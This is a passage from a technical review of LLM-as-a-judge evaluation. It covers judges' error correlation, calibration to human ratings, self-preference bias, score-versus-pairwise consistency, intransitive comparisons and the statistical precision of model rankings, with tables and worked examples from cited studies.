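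The only statistically reliable gains between neighbouring sizes or releases came from moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No new MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it. The ranking of the judges also changed from one dataset to another.

Only Judge's Verdict involves grading answers one at a time. The largest Qwen3 model matched the labels less often than the smallest on this task, but 200 items are too few to show that it was worse. Yang and colleagues list Spearman's rank correlation as a measure for this task but report only exact matches. A judge that put every answer in the right order but graded too harshly would do badly on exact matches, so we can't tell from these figures whether a judge graded too harshly or put answers in the wrong order.

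The researchers also sampled each judge several times on LLMBar at temperature 0.7 to check whether it repeats its own errors. The correlation between a judge's errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. If a judge that is right 60% of the time makes an error, its second vote on the same item would be wrong 40% of the time with independent errors, 82% with a correlation of 0.7, and 97% with a correlation of 0.95.

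These correlations are between one judge's repeated votes, so they don't show how much two different judges' mistakes overlap. But groups of different judges performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent, which suggests that several judges make some of the same mistakes.

### When can human ratings correct a judge?

Human ratings are the obvious target for a linear correction. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained people as judges of 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents in retail and telecom. The evaluation covered ten measures, such as how efficiently the agent used its turns and whether it asked for confirmation before an irreversible action.

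The judges and the human raters often agreed on which measures scored high or low but differed on the scores themselves. In retail, the correlation between the judge's averages and the main human rater's was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecom, it was only 0.30 and 0.59. These correlations compare averages across the ten measures, so they don't show whether a judge can tell a good conversation from a bad one.

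Even the strong retail result depends heavily on one measure, the number of turns needed to recover from an error. This count can exceed 1, while the other measures mostly stay between 0 and 1. Leaving it out lowers the retail correlations to about 0.70 and 0.76. With all ten measures included, Spearman's correlation, which is less sensitive to one large value, was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 for GPT-5.

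The judge models scored lower than people on some measures and higher on others. For safety before irreversible actions in telecom, the human average was 0.99 and the judges' averages were about 0.2. Singh and colleagues describe the people as stricter, but they define a higher value as a safer agent, so the judges were stricter. For reaching the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error, the human average was 0.05 and the judges gave about 0.3. Applying the same correction to all ten measures would therefore make some of them worse.

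Singh and colleagues propose fitting a separate linear correction for each measure, but only where human raters agree. The gap between the highest and lowest human averages was typically 11% of their mean for accuracy on details such as order numbers, and 77% for reaching the goal after a recognition error. In one retail set-up, the three raters' averages for reaching the goal were 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26, so corrections fitted to the first and second raters would give very different results.

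This is a good reason not to calibrate a judge against one person's ratings of a disputed quality. It is a less convincing reason not to use the average of many raters, which can be stable even when individuals disagree. Even when raters agree, calibration also requires the judge's scores to rise and fall with theirs from one conversation to the next. Otherwise, a linear correction can fix the scores' average level but can't make them informative.

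### Do judges favour their own answers?

Besides being harsher or more lenient overall, a judge model may favour its own answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared win rates from model judges with those from people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to determine whether judges are biased towards their own answers. They also couldn't easily run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may change its quality.

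A judge model that gives its own answers a high win rate may not be biased, since those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the win rate that a panel of three other models gave the same answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, and the panel gave them 54.5%, so this comparison does not suggest that Qwen favoured its own answers. The panel is an imperfect standard, as it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs in a separate check.

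On this measure, small models seemed far more biased than large ones, though poor judging could explain much of the difference. The excess win rate was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. If a weak model deserves to win 8% of its comparisons but picks winners at random, it will give itself 50%, which looks like a bias of 42 points even though the model has no preference for its own answers.

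Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this problem. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than an opponent's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that opponent:

self-preference = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

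A judge that guesses would score zero. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. The remaining self-preference was uneven and tended to be higher in larger models, the reverse of the earlier pattern. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it was −0.2 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 4.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The test covers only cases where the judge should have voted against itself, so it isn't directly comparable with the panel method. But it suggests that the extreme bias of small judges was mostly due to poor judgement.

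Both of these studies used pairwise comparisons. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) collected scores as well. Eight recent models answered 620 medical questions, and each then judged all eight answers to a question together, with the models' names removed. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the answers from best to worst. The researchers compared how a judge treated its own answer with how the other seven treated it.

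| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Places higher in its own ranking | Difference in its own score | Comparisons its own answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Raw scores can hide this preference, because a strict judge can mark its own answers down but mark other models' answers down further. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

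Random error can't explain the results for the best models, because it would tend to push a top answer down the ranking. It might explain some of the effect for the Qwen models, whose answers ranked near the bottom and had little room to fall. The study had no human ratings of these answers, so it doesn't prove that the other judges were right.

Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the average effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so recognising a name was not the main cause. Style is a more likely explanation, as a judge may favour answers written the way it writes. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in a common style, the excess win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points.

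Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores suggest that the choice of judge can change which model scores higher, even when judges grade answers one at a time. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini's, while the other four judges scored them 0.11 to 0.19 points below Gemini's. Correcting for GPT-5.2's overall severity would not remove this disagreement, because it would shift both models' scores equally.

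## Does a judge's scoring match its own pairwise verdicts?

Under the measurement model, even an unbiased judge will sometimes contradict itself when two answers are close. To measure how often real judges do this, researchers have the same judge model score answers separately and compare them in pairs, then check the winner implied by the scores against the pairwise verdict. Where the counts allow an estimate, the two methods rarely pick opposite winners. Far more often, one picks a winner and the other gives a tie.

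### Ties and reversals in GPT-4's judgements

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers from six chat models, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing answers in pairs. On the first turn of the MT-Bench questions, its scores and pairwise verdicts agreed 97% of the time with ties left out, but only 70% with ties counted. The vote counts published with these percentages allow an estimate of how the two methods disagreed in the remaining cases.

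Both methods produced a winner in 662 of the 1,138 cases. The winner was the same in 97% of these, or about 642, and different in about 20. The methods agreed on 70% of all cases, or about 797, so about 155 of the agreements were ties. In the remaining cases, about 321, only one method produced a winner.

The same steps work for the second turn and for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models.

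| Outcome | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 642 | 691 | 1,869 |
| Opposite winners (reversal) | 20 | 36 | 98 |
| Tie in both | 155 | 122 | 268 |
| Winner in one, tie in the other | 321 | 312 | 733 |
| Total | 1,138 | 1,161 | 2,968 |

These are estimates from rounded percentages. On the first turn, the true number of reversals could be from 17 to 23, and the number of shared ties from 146 to 163. That uncertainty is too small to change the finding that most mismatches involve a tie on one side. Such ties account for 94% of the mismatches on the first turn, 90% on the second and 88% in Chatbot Arena.

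The counts don't show how many of the 321 one-sided ties came from each method, though Zheng and colleagues report that scoring produced more ties overall.

GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and counting a changed verdict as a tie hides some reversals, where scores and comparisons pick opposite winners. In the earlier example of two answers half a point apart, reversals occur on 32% of such pairs when the judge makes a single comparison. Suppose the judge is just as noisy but compares the answers in both orders, with independent noise and no position bias, and a split counts as a tie. Reversals fall to 16%, while cases where only one method names a winner rise from 26% to 47%.

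Zheng and colleagues conclude from the high agreement that GPT-4 has "a relatively stable internal rubric". The 97% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it covers only the 58% of cases in which both methods named a winner, and those are probably the easiest. In Chatbot Arena, with ties excluded, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched its own scores 95% of the time, about as often as they matched the pairwise verdicts of GPT-3.5 (94%) and Claude (95%). With ties counted, however, they matched its own scores more often (72%) than they matched the verdicts of either other judge (66%).

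Ties remain common with a newer judge and a much finer scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study of picking the best of several answers, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. The scale has 101 whole numbers, so rounding can't explain the ties, and GPT-5 must have used only a few of those numbers. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always named a winner, although the prompt allowed a tie. The paper concludes that direct comparison recovered differences that didn't show in the scores. Yagubyan takes a less favourable view of winners picked from answers with nearly equal scores.

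### What counts as a conflict in TrustJudge

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured the mismatch for a wider set of judges. Their conflict ratio is the share of answer pairs for which the scores and the pairwise verdict disagree on whether A wins, B wins or the two tie. For example, there is a conflict if A scores 4 and B scores 3 but the verdict is a tie or a win for B, or if both score 4 but the verdict is a win for either one.

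A case where one method gives a tie and the other picks a winner therefore counts as much as a reversal, where they pick opposite winners. By this definition, GPT-4's first-turn judgements from 2023 have a conflict ratio of 30%, even though fewer than 2% of the cases were reversals.

The test used 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The answers came from models ranging in strength from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4o. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared every pair in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, it counted as a tie. The conflict ratio was 23.32% for Llama 3.1 70B, 27.95% for GPT-4o, 29.73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.65% for Llama 3.2 3B.

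The abstract describes these conflicts as cases where lower-rated answers beat higher-rated ones. The 23.32% figure is only an upper limit on the rate of such reversals, because the ratio doesn't separate them from ties. The judges also ran at temperature 1, so some of the conflicts come from run-to-run variation.

The five-point scale also makes ties more likely. A gap of 0.7 points on a ten-point scale shrinks to 0.31 on a five-point one, which raises the chance of a tie from 30% to 69% under the earlier rounding rule. The paper describes the five-point scale as the one used in MT-Bench, but MT-Bench's prompt specifies a rating from 1 to 10, so the 23.32% figure is not an estimate for MT-Bench's own format. The conflict ratios fell when Wang and colleagues tried scales of 10 and 100 points.

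A lower conflict ratio doesn't always mean better scores. Suppose a judge gives equal scores to both answers in 100 pairs but names a winner in every comparison, so all 100 pairs are conflicts. If the tied scores are broken by coin toss, about 50 pairs will match the verdicts and the rest will become reversals. The conflict ratio halves, although the coin tosses carry no information about the answers. The same caution applies to any remedy that works by making scores finer, including the one Wang and colleagues propose, which averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

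Wang and colleagues also found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a conflict ratio of 58.75%, about twice that of the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge, but comparing two models isn't enough to test that explanation.

Three larger judges also assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Their average conflict ratios were between 45.73% and 52.20%, although narrower criteria might be expected to bring scores and comparisons closer together. The ratio for Llama 3.1 70B was more than double its ratio in the main test. The questions in this smaller test all came from Arena-Hard, which may explain part of the increase.

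### Easy and hard pairs

If close answers cause most of the mismatches, agreement should fall when the answers become more alike. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question.

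Thirteen judges scored each answer twice. The researchers averaged each judge's two scores and checked whether the answer with the higher average also won that judge's pairwise comparison. The last column below shows how often the pairwise verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Scores match verdicts, easy set | Scores match verdicts, hard set | Verdict changes with order, hard set |
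|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3% | 40.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.1% | 20.2% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% | 46.4% |

Of the thirteen judges, GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement between its scores and its pairwise verdicts on both sets, and every judge's agreement was lower on the hard set. Agreement of 41.5% doesn't mean that the scores and verdicts favoured opposite answers in the other 58.5% of pairs. Feng and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how ties count, and the results suggest that ties matter a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B reached 40.3% agreement on the hard set, although its verdict stayed the same in only 42.7% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Either nearly all of those stable verdicts matched the scores, or a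 tie in both methods also counts as agreement. The second explanation seems more likely for a small judge on hard pairs.

A judge can be consistent in pairwise comparisons and still disagree with its own scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed with the order of the answers in only a quarter of the hard pairs, the lowest rate of any judge, but they matched its scores in less than a third of those pairs. Order effects can't account for most of the mismatches, so the scores must often have been tied or favoured the other answer.

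Tied scores may also explain the oddly low agreement on safety questions in the easy set, where seven of the thirteen judges were below 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement was 34.4% on safety questions and 78.5% on factual ones. Several models may refuse a dangerous request equally well, which would give a judge little reason to score their answers differently. Feng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

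They attribute the mismatch between the two methods to the judges' poorly calibrated internal scoring scale. The results can be explained without this, because noise alone can produce many mismatches when two answers are close in quality.

Another of their explanations is "situational preference", meaning that a judge changes its criteria depending on which answers it is looking at. To test this, they had a judge write one list of criteria for each question and use it for every pair. Order-related changes on the hard set fell by 16.1%, which is decent evidence that shifting criteria are part of the problem, but most of the inconsistency remained.

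When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation before the verdict, agreement between scores and verdicts fell for nine of the thirteen judges on the easy set but rose for nine on the hard set.

*FairJudge*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains judges to avoid contradictions between the two formats. This training could make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. For example, if a judge overrates confident-sounding answers in both formats, its scores and verdicts can match and still be wrong.

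### Can comparisons run in a circle?

Comparisons can also contradict one another, which single scores can't do. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A judge that compares the answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no ranking fits its verdicts. (The earlier circle among three models arose from averaging over different questions. This one arises within a single question.)

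Scores can avoid circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and still be inaccurate. A judge that scored each answer at random would never produce a circle, while one that picked winners at random would produce one in a quarter of all sets of three answers.

Ties allow a milder contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This can be reasonable. Suppose the three answers have qualities of 7.8, 7.4 and 7.0, and the judge can only detect differences of half a point or more. It will judge neighbouring answers to be tied but correctly prefer the first to the last.

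Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of contradiction in sets of four and five answers.

| Judge | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |

Larger sets of answers contain contradictions more often mainly because they contain more triples. Four answers form four triples, and five answers form ten. If contradictions were independent, the figures for sets of four would imply a rate of about 2% per triple for Llama 3.1 70B and 3% for GPT-4o. At those rates, about 17% and 27% of the sets of five would contain contradictions, close to what Wang and colleagues found.

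Wang and colleagues say that most of the contradictions involve ties, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) puts the share at 85–90%, citing their study. Some of the remaining contradictions may not be true circles either, because the formal definition of a circular contradiction includes cases in which A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C.

For SAGE, Feng and colleagues instead calculated how many of a judge's verdicts on each question would have to change before all of them fitted some ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has 15 pairs of answers, judged in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. A pair whose verdict depends on the order always needs at least one change, since no ranking can place A both above and below B. Multiplying the share of such pairs by 15 therefore gives the number of changes per question that come from order alone.

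| Judge | Changes needed, easy set | Due to order alone | Changes needed, hard set | Due to order alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.09 | 1.08 | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.16 | 2.15 | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.49 | 2.40 | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.41 | 3.32 | 8.87 | 8.60 |

Feng and colleagues present this total as a test of whether a judge's preferences are logically coherent as a whole, but it adds little to the simpler test of swapping the order of two answers. For GPT-5-Chat on the hard set, contradictions between pairs add only 0.16 changes per question. The total doesn't count circles directly, and it may miss some because an order-dependent pair can go either way in the final ranking.

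Twenty graduate students judged a sample of the same material. On the hard set, their verdicts needed 6.52 changes per question, about as many as GPT-5-Chat's, but the order of the answers accounted for only 4.98 of them. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreement between students and don't show how consistent any one student was.

### Why circles are so rare

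Brocai and Becker looked for circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, separately from contradictions that involve ties. Six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3 12B, compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. They judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The reported share of circles was 0.0% for all six judges on both sets of texts. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, two of the three pairs tied and the third had a winner.

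The sample was probably small. The percentages are all close to multiples of 0.41 for the school texts and 0.44 for the essays, which would fit samples of 243 and 225 triples. A sample of about 240 triples could contain no circles even if the true rate were as high as about 1.2%.

The procedure also makes circles unlikely, even for a judge that guesses every time, so a rate of zero circles is less impressive than it sounds. With one comparison per pair, 25% of a guessing judge's triples would form a circle. If the judge must pick the same answer in both orders to declare a winner, half of all pairs become ties and the rate of full circles falls to about 3%. The milder contradiction then appears in 38% of triples.

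The number of contradictions correlated closely with the number of order-dependent verdicts (0.93 across the judges and texts). Both were concentrated among pairs that people had rated as similar. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the closest ratings and 96% in the quarter with the widest gaps. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Brocai and Becker, 2025), which compared whole chat models on the AlpacaEval questions, also found contradictions mostly among close pairs.

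They argue that these failures do little harm to a ranking, and the Bradley–Terry model explains why. If the better answer A is ahead of B by 0.1 on the model's logarithmic scale, A wins 52.5% of their comparisons, so a win for B is unsurprising and barely affects the estimated strengths. If the gap is 3, A wins 95.3%, and a win for B is strong evidence against the correct order. In the most extreme example, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict after a swap for only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet its ranking correlated with the human one almost as well (0.676 against 0.691).

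The argument depends on having many items that vary widely in quality, as in these two collections of school writing. It is weaker for choosing between two good answers, or for a leaderboard whose top models are nearly equal. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and the models they rank become closer in quality.

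## Do average scores and win rates rank models in the same order?

Average scores and win rates usually rank models in much the same order if the judge is strong and the models clearly differ in quality. A model can still have a higher win rate but a lower average score than another, for example when its answers are slightly better most of the time but occasionally very bad. Both methods are least reliable for models of nearly equal strength, which developers often need to compare.

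### Why an average is steadier than a single score

A judge with unreliable single scores can still rank models well, because errors that vary from question to question partly cancel out in an average. The standard error measures how much uncertainty remains:

standard error = standard deviation of the question averages ÷ √(number of questions)

MT-Bench gives a model two ratings on each of 80 questions. If the mean of the two ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the model's overall score has a standard error of 2 ÷ √80, or about 0.22, and a 95% margin of about ±0.44. A model that scores 7.9 could then have a true average from about 7.5 to 8.3 across all questions of this kind.

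Running the judge again barely narrows that margin. Yagubyan's judges had about 0.6 points of noise in each score, which contributes a variance of 0.18 to the average of two ratings. The total variance between question averages is 4, so even removing all the noise with unlimited reruns would only cut the standard error from 0.224 to 0.219. Halving the standard error would take 320 questions.

The margin of ±0.44 applies when generalizing beyond the 80 test questions. If only these 160 answers matter, the only uncertainty is the judge's noise, which has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √160, or about 0.05. That is still larger than the 0.02 points that separated five models in the middle of the 2023 table.

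### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models whose margins overlap may still differ reliably if they answered the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, and this shared effect cancels in the difference between them:

standard error of the difference = √((a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b) ÷ n)

Here a and b are the standard deviations of the two models' question averages, r is the correlation between them, and n is the number of questions. If both standard deviations are 2, the correlation is 0.7, and both models answer the same 80 questions, the standard error is 0.17. If each model answered a different set of 80 questions, the standard error would be 0.32, and each model would need about 267 questions to bring it down to 0.17. With the 80 shared questions, one model has to lead by about 0.34 points before the difference is statistically clear.

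Win rates have the same advantage, because each comparison uses one question for both models. But 80 comparisons without ties give a margin of about ±11 percentage points around an even result, so a win rate of 60% is barely distinguishable from 50%. Turning score differences into wins and losses also discards their size. If the differences follow a normal curve, counting wins takes about 57% more questions than averaging the differences to detect the same small gap. Direct comparisons can make up for this loss if the judge's verdicts are less noisy than the difference between two of its scores.

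### Errors that averaging can't remove

Adding questions doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias in favour of one model. If a judge adds 0.3 points to every answer in a certain style, a model that always writes in that style will have an average score 0.3 points too high, whether it answers 80 questions or 8,000.

An error that affects all models alike is less harmful, but it can still change their order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found, however, that when there are only two possible scores, the order is preserved if the judge behaves the same way towards every model. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Models that give good answers 70% and 60% of the time then get pass rates of 72% and 66%, so they stay in the same order.

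With three or more possible scores, a judge whose behaviour is constant can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose answers deserve a 1, 2 or 3, and the judge grades the 1s and 3s correctly but gives the 2s an average of only 1.2. Model A's answers all deserve a 2, while model B's answers deserve a 3 on 40% of questions and a 1 on the rest. A should average 2 and B 1.8, but the judge's averages are 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B. MT-Bench has ten possible scores, so its averages could be distorted in many similar ways.

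### Eighteen models ranked both ways

Zheng and colleagues made the first comparison of model rankings in 2023, plotting the average win rates of six models on MT-Bench and nine in Chatbot Arena. The curves from model judges closely followed those from people. The six models were easy to rank, though, because only GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had MT-Bench scores less than a point apart. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were far apart.

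In their results, averaging win rates over several opponents also hid a difference between two models. On mathematics questions, GPT-4 had an average win rate of 66.1% and GPT-3.5 had 63.8%, although GPT-4 was clearly better in both direct comparisons and single-answer scores.

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models with 12 judges, varying the questions, the format and how they combined the judgements. For single-answer grading, they used a 0–9 scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned it. For pairwise comparison, the judge had to pick a winner and saw every pair in both orders.

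The table gives the Spearman correlation between each ranking and Chatbot Arena's human ranking, using the 500 Arena-Hard questions. The third column uses the same scores as the second, but the researchers turned them into wins and losses before ranking the models.

| Judge | Average score | Scores turned into wins | Comparisons of all pairs | Comparisons with GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
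| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The format hardly matters for the two strongest judges. The 18 models form 153 pairs, and the Kendall correlations imply that GPT-4o's average scores put 10 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 15 for its direct comparisons. The two rankings could therefore differ on 5 to 25 pairs.

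The format matters much more for some of the other judges, but which format works better varies. Llama 3.1 70B ranked models far better by comparing answers, while GPT-4o-mini did better by scoring them. Gao and colleagues found that many smaller judges gave nearly the same score to most answers, which made their averages almost useless. Turning the scores into wins preserves small differences between answers to the same question. This improved Llama 3.1 8B's ranking but made Qwen's worse, so it isn't a dependable fix.

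Comparing all pairs also took 17 times as many judge calls as scoring. When both methods used the same number of calls, comparisons still did somewhat better with some of the open-weight judges, while scores did slightly better with the strong judges. For a fixed number of calls, comparing answers on more questions worked better than making more comparisons per question, which fits the formula for the standard error.

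### Scores against a fixed opponent

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger set of models. Ten language models used several formats to judge 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard questions, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's for the 59 models that appeared in both. The average Kendall correlation was 0.75 for scores from 0 to 100, 0.74 for five verbal grades and 0.71 for comparisons with a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4.

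Scores had a statistically significant but small advantage. A Kendall's tau of 0.75 means that about 12.5% of model pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.71 means 14.5%. GPT-4o was an exception and did better with comparisons. The comparison format may also have been poor, because the judge had to choose among five outcomes, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Gao and colleagues found that such five-way verdicts usually produced worse rankings than a simple choice.

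*JuStRank* also separates the effect of averaging from that of the judging format. Gera and colleagues ranked the models from the same judgements by average, median, win rate and Bradley–Terry strength, and the choice made no significant difference. The judge model had the largest effect. Most judges also shared some preferences. They rated Athene-70B too highly, often placing it first, and gave GPT-4-0613 a median rank of 38, although people ranked it 27th. Averaging over 500 questions did not remove these errors, and more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

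In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to 1,024 requests from real users. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 and also compared each model's answers with those of three opponents of different strength. In the comparisons, a much better answer earned 1 point, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, while worse answers lost the same amounts. The pairwise measure therefore partly reflects the size of each win, unlike an ordinary win rate.

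| Correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, 14 models | 0.940 | 0.973 |
| Spearman, 14 models | 0.943 | 0.978 |
| Kendall, 14 models | 0.846 | 0.912 |
| Pearson, top 6 models | 0.955 | 0.984 |

Pairwise comparisons did better on all four measures but cost three to four times as much. The result for the top six models is too imprecise to support either method, because with so few models a correlation of 0.955 has a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.995.

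For 29 *WildBench* models with both results, the two methods give opposite orders for 34 of the 406 pairs, or 8%. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above Claude 3 Opus in the pairwise comparisons, but Opus scored about 0.4 points higher on the ten-point scale. A gap that large over 1,024 tasks is unlikely to be noise. A few very bad answers from Gemini could have caused it, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

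### How well a benchmark separates models

A benchmark's ranking can correlate well with the human ranking even when many neighbouring models are statistically tied. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, therefore also compared benchmarks by their separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard had clearly better separability than existing benchmarks and 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, and each evaluation cost $20.

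Arena-Hard uses pairwise comparisons and separates models better than MT-Bench, but this is weak evidence that comparisons are better than scores. Its 500 questions alone would make its margins of error 2.5 times narrower than MT-Bench's. The choice of questions also matters. With the same judge and format, Gao and colleagues usually got rankings closer to the human ranking from Arena-Hard's questions than from AlpacaEval's.

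A benchmark with high separability can still rank models in the wrong order. If a judge consistently prefers one model's style, enough questions will place that model above a better one with high confidence. The Arena-Hard paper therefore also measures whether the benchmark and the human ranking agree on the order of the model pairs they separate.

### Do rankings from comparisons reflect accuracy?

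All of these studies use human preferences as the standard, and people may prefer a model for reasons other than correctness. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) instead used five benchmarks with known answers, including graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark by accuracy and then had judges rank them without seeing the correct answers. In one format, the judge compared pairs of answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the verdicts into a ranking. In the other, the judge marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted, a much coarser scale than 1–10.

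| Judge | Kendall correlation with accuracy, comparisons | The same, separate marks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Separate scores and comparisons were about equally good on average for the three strongest judges, although comparisons took two to five times as many calls. Comparisons were more useful when the judge couldn't answer the questions itself. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 4.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, but its comparisons had a correlation of 0.56 with accuracy, compared with 0.24 for its separate scores.

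Phi-4's absolute standard failed on SimpleQA because it marked 77% of the unattempted answers as incorrect, which penalised models for admitting that they didn't know. The accuracy ranking counted only attempted questions, so Phi-4's marks correlated with it at −0.48. Gemma was an exception among the weak judges, because its separate marks correlated with the SimpleQA accuracy ranking more strongly (0.67) than its comparisons did (0.24). It accepted 91% of the attempted answers, but the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models.

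Nearly 58% of the pairs contained two correct or two incorrect answers, yet a ranking based only on those pairs still had an average correlation of 0.68 with accuracy. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this correlation to models that keep repeating text after their final answer. When they added repetition to one answer, o3's preference for it fell from 65% to 29%. Less accurate models repeated themselves more often, so the judge's bias against repetition happened to favour accurate models. That cue would be less useful for ranking models that all stop after their final answer.

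### Models of similar strength

As with the ICC, a wide range of quality can make an imprecise ranking method look excellent. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7 between question averages, each MT-Bench average has an error of about 0.12 points that other models don't share. The expected correlation between the measured averages and the true ones is then

correlation = spread ÷ √(spread² + 0.12²)

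where the spread is the standard deviation of the models' true averages. If the spread is 1 point, the correlation is 0.99. If it is 0.1 points, the correlation falls to about 0.63, although the judge and the questions are the same.

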